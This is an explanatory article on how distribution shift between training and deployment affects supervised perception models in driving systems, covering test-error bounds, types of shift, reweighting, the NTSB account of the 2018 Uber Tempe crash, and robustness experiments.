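# Training and inference in supervised learning: how distribution shift affects the safety of driving systems

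## How a supervised model is trained and used, and how the two phases can differ

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which engineers fit a model to examples that each pair an input with the correct output, called the label. The input might be a camera image, and the label a set of rectangles marking the people in it. In the first phase, training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce its error on the examples (the training dataset). In the second phase, inference, the model makes predictions on new inputs, normally with its parameters fixed. Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars both rely on supervised models, mostly neural networks with millions of parameters.

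Training examples come from particular roads, seasons and hours, but the vehicle may be driven in other conditions. The training distribution describes how often each kind of input and label occurs in the training data, and the deployment distribution describes how often each occurs in use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A model that is accurate under the training distribution can perform poorly under the deployment distribution even though its parameters have not changed, and in a vehicle a poor prediction can lead to a collision.

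### A pedestrian detector, from the first recording to the road

Suppose a company wants software that finds pedestrians in images from a forward-facing camera. It sends out cars to record video, engineers pick frames from the recordings, and annotators draw a box around every pedestrian. The annotators follow a written guideline that defines what counts as correct, including whether to box a person pushing a bicycle or someone half hidden behind a van. The company's choice of where and when to record fixes most of the training distribution before training begins. Some scenes will be scarce whatever the company does, because nobody can stage a child running in front of a fast car.

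The network takes the pixel values of a frame and computes, for each of many candidate boxes, a probability that the box contains a pedestrian. At first these probabilities are arbitrary. A loss function measures how much each one disagrees with the label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For a box that contains a pedestrian, the loss is 0.11 if the network's probability is 0.9, 2.30 if it is 0.1, and 4.61 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A second term penalises the distance between the edges of the predicted box and those of the annotator's box.

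Training means making the average loss small. The lecture slides in Duke University's *Validation and Testing* define this average, the empirical risk, as

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th image and its label, f_θ for the network, ℓ for the loss and n for the number of examples. The usual way to reduce it is gradient descent. For every parameter, the algorithm works out how fast the average loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly (the gradient), and then moves the parameter a small step the opposite way:

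θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ).

The step size η is the learning rate. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the network's output is the predicted probability minus the label. A missed pedestrian (label 1, probability 0.1) gives a gradient of −0.9, so the step raises the score for that box sharply, while a pedestrian already at 0.99 gives −0.01 and leads to very little change. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images, takes a step, and repeats this many times.

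Training minimises an unweighted average error, so rare conditions affect the result very little. Suppose one training frame in a thousand shows fog, and the detector errs on 40% of foggy frames and 1% of clear ones. Halving the error in fog would lower the average error by 0.02 percentage points, as would reducing the error in clear weather from 1.00% to 0.98%.

Before training starts, the engineers divide the labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set for gradient descent and the validation set to choose everything that gradient descent does not: the size of the network, the learning rate, when to stop, and how high a probability must be before the detector reports a pedestrian. They keep the test set aside for a final measurement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a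 review from the University of York, treats this separation as part of the safety evidence, because developers have only the training set during learning and independent testers verify the finished model. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so each drive has to go entirely into one set, or the test set will contain near-copies of training images.

After training, the engineers fix the parameters and install the network in the car. For each live frame, the software crops and rescales the image as it did in training, runs it through the network once, discards boxes that score below the chosen threshold and passes the rest on. At 30 frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels just under half a metre between frames. Live frames have no labels, so the software cannot compute a loss or directly measure whether its detections are right. The parameters stay the same until the engineers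 train and release a new version.

The pedestrian detector is one part of a larger system. Hodge and colleagues' review divides autonomous systems into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a car, sensors supply images and distance measurements. Perception, which includes the pedestrian detector, turns these into a list of surrounding objects. Prediction forecasts how the objects will move, and planning chooses the car's path, which low-level controllers convert into steering and braking. The detector's errors affect the later steps, because prediction cannot forecast the movement of a person whom perception missed.

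Engineers also use supervised models in the later stages, with different labels. Labelling data for prediction takes almost no extra work, because a recording of traffic already contains the labels. The input is the first few seconds of a road user's movement, and the label is where that road user then went. One dataset in *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a paper on detecting shift in trajectory prediction, has 388,406 training sequences. For planning, engineers can use behaviour cloning, which fits a model to the recorded actions of skilled drivers. Using such a model is more complicated, because its steering determines what its camera records next.

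### What a held-out test can promise

When a company quotes a test error as the error to expect on the road, it assumes that the training data, the test data and the live inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, and Hodge and colleagues also call it the "closed-world assumption". Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, considers it critical to the performance of driving models and hard to guarantee when seasons and weather vary.

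If the assumption holds, the test score comes with a real guarantee. Count a frame as an error if the detector misses a pedestrian in it or reports one who is not there. Let e be the unknown probability of an error on a random frame, and ê the share of errors among n test frames. For a fixed model, each test frame is like a toss of the same biased coin, and the average of many independent tosses rarely strays far from the coin's true bias. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact. In the form that Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, apply to the accuracy of a fixed classifier, the chance that ê and e differ by more than

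√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

is at most δ. With 100,000 test frames and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.43 percentage points. A detector that errs on 1.04% of the test frames therefore has, with at least 95% confidence, a true error below 1.47%.

That margin is wider than it needs to be, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare the errors are. A tighter method finds the largest true error rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors is still δ. Here, that upper limit is about 1.1%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to report this kind of test set bound with their results.

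The guarantee holds only if the model does not depend on the test frames. It does not apply to the training frames, because gradient descent chose the parameters to fit them. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains why the standard concentration results fail there. Reusing a test set also weakens the guarantee. If engineers compare 1,000 finished candidates on the same 100,000 frames, the margin must grow from 0.43 to 0.73 points to hold for all of them at once. If they then use the scores to design new candidates, even the wider margin does not cover the new ones. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes how researchers across a whole field gradually overfit to shared benchmarks in the same way.

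The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy with video. An hour at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, but they may all show one district in one kind of weather. Using n = 108,000 in the formula would then badly overstate the evidence.

Now let the deployment distribution change. The inequality stays true, because it concerns the distribution that produced the test frames. What fails is the next step, in which somebody takes the error under that distribution for the error on the road. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

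R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ,

where R_P(f) is the average loss of model f under the training distribution P, R_Q(f) its average loss under the deployment distribution Q, and Δ the price of moving from P to Q. More test data from P will pin down R_P(f) as closely as anyone likes. It gives no information about Δ unless somebody adds an assumption about how P and Q are related.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

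Researchers commonly classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs x and labels y stays the same. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the correct output for a given input, P(y | x), does not. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that checks datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. The correct label for a car is the same in fog, but the training set contained few images like these.

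In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(y), changes, while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. A detector can then miss pedestrians even when they look like those in its training data. Suppose 2% of candidate boxes in suburban training data contain a pedestrian, compared with 20% in a city centre, and a certain blurred dark shape is four times as likely to appear in a box with a pedestrian as in one without. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shape is a person is about 7.5% in the suburb and 50% in the city. A detector that still assigns it 7.5% in the city, and has a reporting threshold of 30%, will discard the shape even though it is a person half the time.

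Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the correct output for the same input changes. For example, the company might revise its annotation guideline so that a person pushing a bicycle is labeled a "pedestrian" instead of a "cyclist". In planning, concept shift can result from differences in traffic law. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping. In New York City this is illegal unless a sign permits it, so identical camera images can require different actions.

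Real shifts usually combine several types. A move from suburb to city changes the backgrounds and the traffic as well as the number of pedestrians. Distinguishing the types is still useful because each implies a different remedy. Under covariate shift, the existing labels remain correct, and the engineers need more images of the new kind. Under concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong, and adding more like them makes the model worse.

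Lu and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, measured how much the distribution of traffic scenarios shifts during ordinary road testing. They kept the version of the driving system fixed and trained a classifier to predict, from a compact numerical description of a scenario, which of two datasets it came from. If the distributions were identical, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. It was right 53.3% of the time for different weeks in one region and 66.5% for different regions in the same week. Doubling the excess over 50% gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares that two distributions give to any one set of scenarios. Sampling error aside, the share of some set of scenarios therefore differs by at least 33 percentage points between the regions, and the share of another differs by at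 least about 7 points between the weeks. The weekly differences came from a test route with more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that made the car slow down.

Developers limit their exposure to such differences by defining an operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. They make no safety claim outside it. Engineers specify this domain in writing, but the data they collect may not match it, so a car can be well within its domain and still meet an input unlike anything in its training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gap with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The detector's domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the model may never learn because it has only a few training images of them. The model may also fail on a sign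 for which the data were adequate, because the engineers' training settings favoured the overall score.

### Mismatches that the engineers introduce

The inputs to a model can change even when the world outside the car stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list causes including a camera that produces blurred images, a sensor mounting that loosens and vibrates, a camera at a new angle, and a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. If a manufacturer fits a new camera to next year's cars, the shift affects every frame those cars record.

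Preprocessing mistakes are easy to miss because the program keeps running. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) describes a typical sequence of steps for a network that steers from camera images. The software cuts 60 rows of pixels off the top and 25 off the bottom, shrinks the rest to 66 by 200 pixels, and converts the colours from red-green-blue to YUV, a format that separates brightness from colour. If the program in the car left out the colour conversion, the array would still have the right size, so the network would accept it and compute a steering angle from the wrong values.

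They also tested a simpler disturbance. They added the same amount to every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 255) in images recorded from a driving simulator, then compared the network's steering with that of the simulator's own controller. The network could barely follow the controller with 80 added, and was clearly no longer steering with 120 added. They put the limit of safe use somewhere between 40 and 80. These numbers do not transfer to any real car, because the test used one small network in a game engine, and on recorded images a bad steering angle has no effect on the next frame. But a camera's exposure setting can shift pixel values in this way even when the road stays the same.

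Reduced numerical precision creates a mismatch by changing the model rather than the data. Engineers often train a network with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, then round its parameters and intermediate results to 8 bits, which allow only 256 distinct values, so that it runs faster on the car's computer. If they choose the range of those values from daytime images, a night scene with headlights may produce intermediate results outside that range, which the software will clip to the nearest limit. The held-out error bound applies only to the version of the network that testers measured. If they measured it before rounding, the bound does not cover the network in the car, and they should repeat the test on the rounded version.

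### The fog calculation

Return to the pedestrian detector, and suppose the following figures.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the detector | 1% | 40% | |
| Share of test frames | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.04% |
| Share of deployed frames | 95% | 5% | 2.95% |

The average error is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 1.04% when fog's share is 0.1%, and 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95% when it is 5%. The average nearly triples because fog became fifty times as common, while the model and its error in each kind of weather stayed the same. The increase equals the change in fog's share times the gap between the two error rates, 0.049 × 39 percentage points, or 1.91 points. The true error is now twice the 1.47% upper bound that Hoeffding's inequality gave for the test distribution.

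The 2.95% error rate also doesn't apply to someone crossing the road on a foggy morning, when the detector's error rate is 40% per frame. How dangerous that is depends on whether the errors cluster. Successive frames share the same fog, distance and grey coat, so a detector that misses the person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next few too. If the errors were independent, it would miss the same person in ten successive frames only about once in ten thousand times.

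Engineers who know the new proportions can correct the average without recording anything new. The method, importance weighting, counts each test frame in proportion to how much commoner its kind is in deployment than in the test:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

A fog frame gets the weight 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, and a clear frame gets 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.95. The weighted average error is then 2.95%, as it should be.

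Weighting the test frames makes the estimate less precise. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 100,000 test frames, 100 of them foggy, the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to about 340,000, so the effective size is about 29,000. Even this figure overstates the precision, because the formula ignores where the errors occur, and all the evidence about fog comes from 100 frames. If the detector fails on 40 of them, a 95% interval for its error in fog runs from roughly 30% to 50%, and the deployed average could be from about 2.5% to 3.5%. About 4,700 frames drawn directly from the deployed mix would give an equally precise estimate of that average.

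Lu and colleagues cap the weights so that a few heavily weighted frames don't dominate the result, but this brings back some of the bias. In the fog example, capping the weight at 20 would give an estimate of 1.80%, which would vary less between test sets but be well below the true value. On their artificial data, where the true value was 0.410, the uncorrected estimate was 0.347 and the capped, reweighted estimate was 0.392, which removed 71% of the error. In real road tests, they used data from one week to estimate how often passengers would have an uncomfortable ride in two later weeks, and came within 1% of the actual values in both. The shifts between those weeks were small. When two datasets differ as a whole, the procedure reports a global shift and does not attempt a local correction.

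The method also assumes that the frames it scales up are typical of the ones they stand for. If all 100 fog frames come from one morning of light mist, a weight of 50 makes them count as 5,000 fog frames, even though they show only light mist.

If the test set has no fog frames, we can't calculate the deployed error by reweighting, because the weight for fog would be 0.05 / 0 and there are no fog results to multiply by it. Fog then lies outside the support of the test distribution, the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of occurring under it. From the data, we can conclude only that the deployed error lies between 0.95%, if the detector never errs in fog, and 5.95%, if it always does.

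Training has the same limit, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Suppose some inputs never occur in training but do occur in deployment, and two possible worlds agree on every training example but have opposite labels on those inputs. A learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same model, which must be wrong on each of those inputs in one world or the other. No algorithm can therefore guarantee low error in both. A model may still succeed on inputs missing from its training data. Fog blurs a pedestrian's outline without turning it into something else, so a detector trained without foggy images may cope quite well with thin fog, though this has to be tested by experiment. Researchers sometimes create such gaps in the training data on purpose. In one test, *Forecasting the Past* removed every left turn from a set of recorded trajectories, trained a predictor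 on the rest, and then presented it with left turns.

### Objects that are not on the list

Missing support has a particular consequence for models that sort objects into classes. Suppose that a classifier's list consists of vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and that a loose horse appears on the road. The network computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

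p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The denominator is the sum over all the classes on the list, so the probabilities always add up to one. The formula has no term for "none of these", so the software always picks a class from the list, the one with the highest probability.

A model can assign a high probability to an input that fits none of its classes. Suppose a clear image of a car scores 8 for vehicle, 5 for pedestrian and 4 for cyclist. Softmax gives "vehicle" 94%. If the horse scores −2, −5 and −6, every class fits badly, but softmax still gives "vehicle" 94% because it depends only on the differences between the scores. As Zhao notes, these probabilities are relative scores among known classes and need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. Judging whether an input is familiar is a separate task that needs a separate method.

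Detectors usually also have a background class, which covers everything the annotators left without a box. The network learned this class from the road surface, hedges, walls and sky in its training images. Classifying the horse as background is hardly better than assigning it to the wrong object class, because the perception system's output will then show an empty road.

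## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it.

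The main public record of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave the investigators a playback of the recorded sensor data, so they could reconstruct the software's outputs to a tenth of a second. The report does not describe the data Uber used to train the system.

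### How the software predicted a path

The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined their output to detect objects and classified each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" if it was unknown. Herzberg, a pedestrian, belonged to one of the specific classes, unlike the loose horse in the earlier example.

The software then predicted where the object would go, using a goal (the movement typical of the object's class) and a tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

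Uber's software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still extend such a person's observed movement to predict that they would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old class. It treated the object as new, with only one position, from which it could not calculate speed or direction.

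### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the timeline in the final report and in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation's public docket.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection; the car is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
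| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Steering around it is no longer possible; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
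| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked an object at her position until the crash. Her tracked positions were enough to predict the collision 3.9 seconds before impact. She was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb, judging by the lane widths in the report, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. If she continued in a straight line at that speed, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb 3.9 seconds later, inside the car's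 lane. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact when this prediction became possible, and steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance.

This is only a rough calculation, and a real tracker has to work with noisy positions. The software could not have done even this, because it had dropped the position from 5.6 seconds when the class changed from vehicle to other. It lost later positions the same way several times.

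*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), a paper on debugging driving software, attributes the wrong prediction, and ultimately the collision, to this loss of history. The goals also contributed. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had stayed the same long enough for the software to have a short history, but it still predicted movement along the lane, as expected of a vehicle or cyclist, while Herzberg was walking across it.

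### Braking, the operator and the company

Uber had limited how hard the system could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 m/s², or for deceleration that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the hazard remained after that second and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the software braked up to those limits. If the collision could not be prevented this way, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

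Under these limits, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have helped little, even without the delay. Deceleration that grows by 5 m/s² each second takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², so the car would have reached that maximum only at about the moment of impact. To brake earlier, the car would have needed a correct prediction or a second system independent of Uber's.

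The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it cannot show that the factory system would have recognised her. A closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research is better evidence on that point. A standard 2017 XC90 either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

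Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

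The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the decline in attention that occurs when people supervise a system that seldom fails. It also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the decision of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

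Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving group had a technical system safety team but no standalone operational safety division and no formal safety plan.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to the ranking of these causes. He accepts the investigators' account of how repeated, uneventful trips make a driver less vigilant, and argues that it is inconsistent to then name the driver as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so the loss of attention was foreseeable. That is a good reason to put more weight on the company's choices, though it doesn't excuse the operator for watching a show at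 the wheel.

### The changes and the rerun

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. By then its engineers had made several changes to the software:

- It keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes.
- It can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes even if this will only soften the impact.
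- It allows deceleration to build four times as fast, by 20 m/s² each second.

Volvo's emergency braking also stays on, now that Uber has moved its radars to another frequency and the two companies have agreed which system's braking command should take priority.

At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

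Uber ran this test itself, on a scene its engineers already knew, so it is weak evidence about how the new software would handle other pedestrians. It also cannot show which change made the difference, because the September version contained all the listed software changes and, according to the NTSB, "other changes".

### An omitted design case or an omitted training example

Uber's software classified objects and assigned them goals in separate steps. It had a class for pedestrians but no goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reprints a popular explanation of the crash that merges these steps, in which the system "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker" and received "unexpected inputs".

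That gap is an omitted design case, a situation the engineers did not provide for. More training images of jaywalkers would not have supplied the missing goal, because the software assigned goals after classifying the object. The rule that discarded the tracking history was also a design decision, and it would have had the same effect on any object whose class kept changing, however common that object was in the training data. The investigators attribute both problems to the system's design. If Uber's software had learned its goals from recorded traffic, the missing goal might have reflected missing examples, but the record contains no evidence that it learned them this way.

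Even when perception works well, a driving system can fail to recognise a danger that its design does not account for. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs a later collision in which a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian it had been tracking for more than half a minute. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for the pedestrian and for a Nissan in the next lane were consistent with a collision between them. The software did not account for collisions between other road users, so it did not recognise the danger, and the Nissan struck the pedestrian before the Cruise car did.

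A missing training example is a different kind of fault. Even if the program has a suitable class and a suitable rule, the classifier may assign the wrong class because the training data lacked similar inputs. Engineers would fix this by adding training data, without rewriting any rule.

The classifier in Tempe assigned Herzberg the wrong class. If it had labelled her a pedestrian from the start and kept that label, the old software might have predicted her crossing from her observed movement, even without a jaywalking goal. The design gaps therefore do not fully explain the failure, and the question about training data is why the classifier never recognised her as a pedestrian.

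The investigators give two explanations of why the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and the two do not fit together well. In the factual part of the report, they write that this happened because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This would explain why the system assigned her no goal, but it would explain the wrong classification only if the classifier took account of an object's position relative to crosswalks, and the report does not describe such a link. In their analysis, they write that the software could identify pedestrians, and that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

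The classifier's training set may have contained few people pushing bicycles across a road at night. If they were rarer there than on the streets of Tempe, this would be a covariate shift. The problem could also have been in the labels. The report does not explain how Uber's annotators labeled a person walking beside a bicycle. If their guidelines grouped such people with cyclists, the classifier would have learned to predict movement along the lane.

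But a classifier can also keep changing its label for an object that is well represented in its training data, when the sensors provide little information. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact, and all the classes after the first came from lidar. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes the same kind of instability in a system with roadside sensors. Its classifier labelled 47 of 48 road users correctly over most of their tracks, but it could switch between classes while its estimate of an object's size was still growing. The one it got wrong was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. The paper suggests giving more weight to an object's most probable class over its whole track, which requires no new training examples. That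 system differs from Uber's, but it shows that unstable labels do not by themselves indicate distribution shift.

Uber already knew about jaywalking from its own testing. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers (the investigators' report uses "occasionally" elsewhere). The operators' training included practice with motorised dummies, and Uber allowed testing at night. A pedestrian crossing in the dark was therefore well within the operational design domain and the deployment distribution.

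This does not establish what was in the training distribution. The report does not identify the recorded scenes that Uber's engineers selected and labelled. Even if a company's cars often pass jaywalkers, its engineers may train the classifier on very few of them.

In Uber's rerun, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Neither a jaywalking goal nor a longer history would obviously change the label from "vehicle" to "pedestrian", so something in perception had probably changed as well. The new label might have come from a classifier trained on more data, or equally from a change in how the software combined its sensors, which the NTSB lists among Uber's changes.

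A direct test would need the software from March 2018 and a labelled set of night-time scenes with people pushing bicycles. Engineers could measure how often the old classifier failed on these scenes, count similar ones in its training set, then retrain it with more of them and change nothing else. Uber has not published such a test. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*), so it never had to defend the software in a civil trial.

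## Experiments with weather, places and seasons absent from training

Unlike the investigators of the Tempe crash, researchers who run an experiment choose the training data, so they know which conditions it lacks. They can measure how much worse a model performs when tested in one of those conditions.

### Two early experiments: corrupted images and foreign cars

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested detectors trained on ordinary photographs with deliberately corrupted images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Some imitated weather, such as snow and fog, and others imitated the effects of a poor camera, such as noise and blur. The detectors had not been trained on any of these corruptions. They measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the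 objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes that match the annotators' more closely.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 36.4 on clean images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and averaged 12.2 on the 75 corrupted versions, a third of its clean score. On PASCAL VOC, a set of simpler everyday photographs, it kept 60% of its clean score. The amount of change in the pixels was a poor predictor of the drop in score. Impulse noise alters only a few pixels but lowered the score far more than fog, which alters the whole image but leaves its local structure intact.

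Real weather lowered detection scores less than the artificial corruptions did. A detector trained on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos, scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Many of the images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, so the small drop in rain is less reassuring. Night had a larger effect, lowering the score of a detector trained on daytime images from 30.0 to 21.5. In realistic synthetic fog with a visibility of about 150 metres, the Cityscapes detector's score fell by almost half, from 36.4 to 18.7.

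In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed the place instead of the weather. They used five datasets of lidar recordings with boxes marked around the cars. One, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and another, from the driverless-car company Waymo, in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. They trained the same detector separately on each dataset and tested each trained version on all five. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than 70% of the volume the two boxes covered together.

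For nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, the detector trained in Germany had an average precision of 11.9, compared with 85.3 for the one trained on Waymo's own data. It found most of the cars but got their sizes wrong. When the researchers corrected the size of each detected car's box, without changing its position or direction, the score rose to 77.1. Lidar measures only the surfaces that face the sensor, so a detector has to estimate the rest of the box from the cars in its training data, and cars in the German data are smaller than those in the American data.

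With an overlap threshold of 0.7, a modest error in size counts as a complete miss. If a predicted box lies inside the true one and is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.65, which is below the threshold. A slightly short box in the right place matters much less for braking than a missing car, so the score of 11.9 overstates the danger.

The same lidar points from the back of a car correspond, on average, to a longer bounding box in California than in Karlsruhe. The correct output for a given input therefore differs between the two places, so this is not purely a covariate shift. Wang and colleagues tried three corrections.

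| | Germany to Waymo | Waymo to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the difference in average car size to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resize the cars in the training data, then train further | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Train further on 10 labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Train on the new place's full dataset | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Adjusting the predicted boxes directly helped little and sometimes did harm, because the detector's estimates had already shifted partway towards the new sizes and the adjustment overshot. Resizing the cars in the training scenes worked much better. The researchers enlarged or shrank each car's box and the lidar points inside it by the difference between the two places' average car dimensions. They needed no labelled scenes from the new place, because the averages can come from vehicle registrations or sales figures.

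### Changing one condition at a time, then several

Both experiments scored detectors on recorded data, so a mistake had no effect on the next input. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, ran closed-loop tests of networks that steer and accelerate directly from a camera image. They used VISTA, a simulator that uses recordings of real drives to generate a view that changes as the simulated car moves. A full run lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds. A run succeeded if no event, such as leaving the road, ended it early.

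The researchers described every test by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained most of the networks only on rural roads in summer, in dry weather and daylight, with cars. They then changed one, two or three factors and recorded how far the success rate fell from its level in the training conditions. The table gives averages across the models.

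| Change between training and test | Drop in success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |

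The largest performance drop from a single change was 84.6%, from training in autumn to testing in spring. This figure may be unreliable because the only autumn-trained model in the paper's comparison of training sets had learned from one recorded drive. Performance fell by 67.4% from training at night to testing by day, more than twice the drop from day to night.

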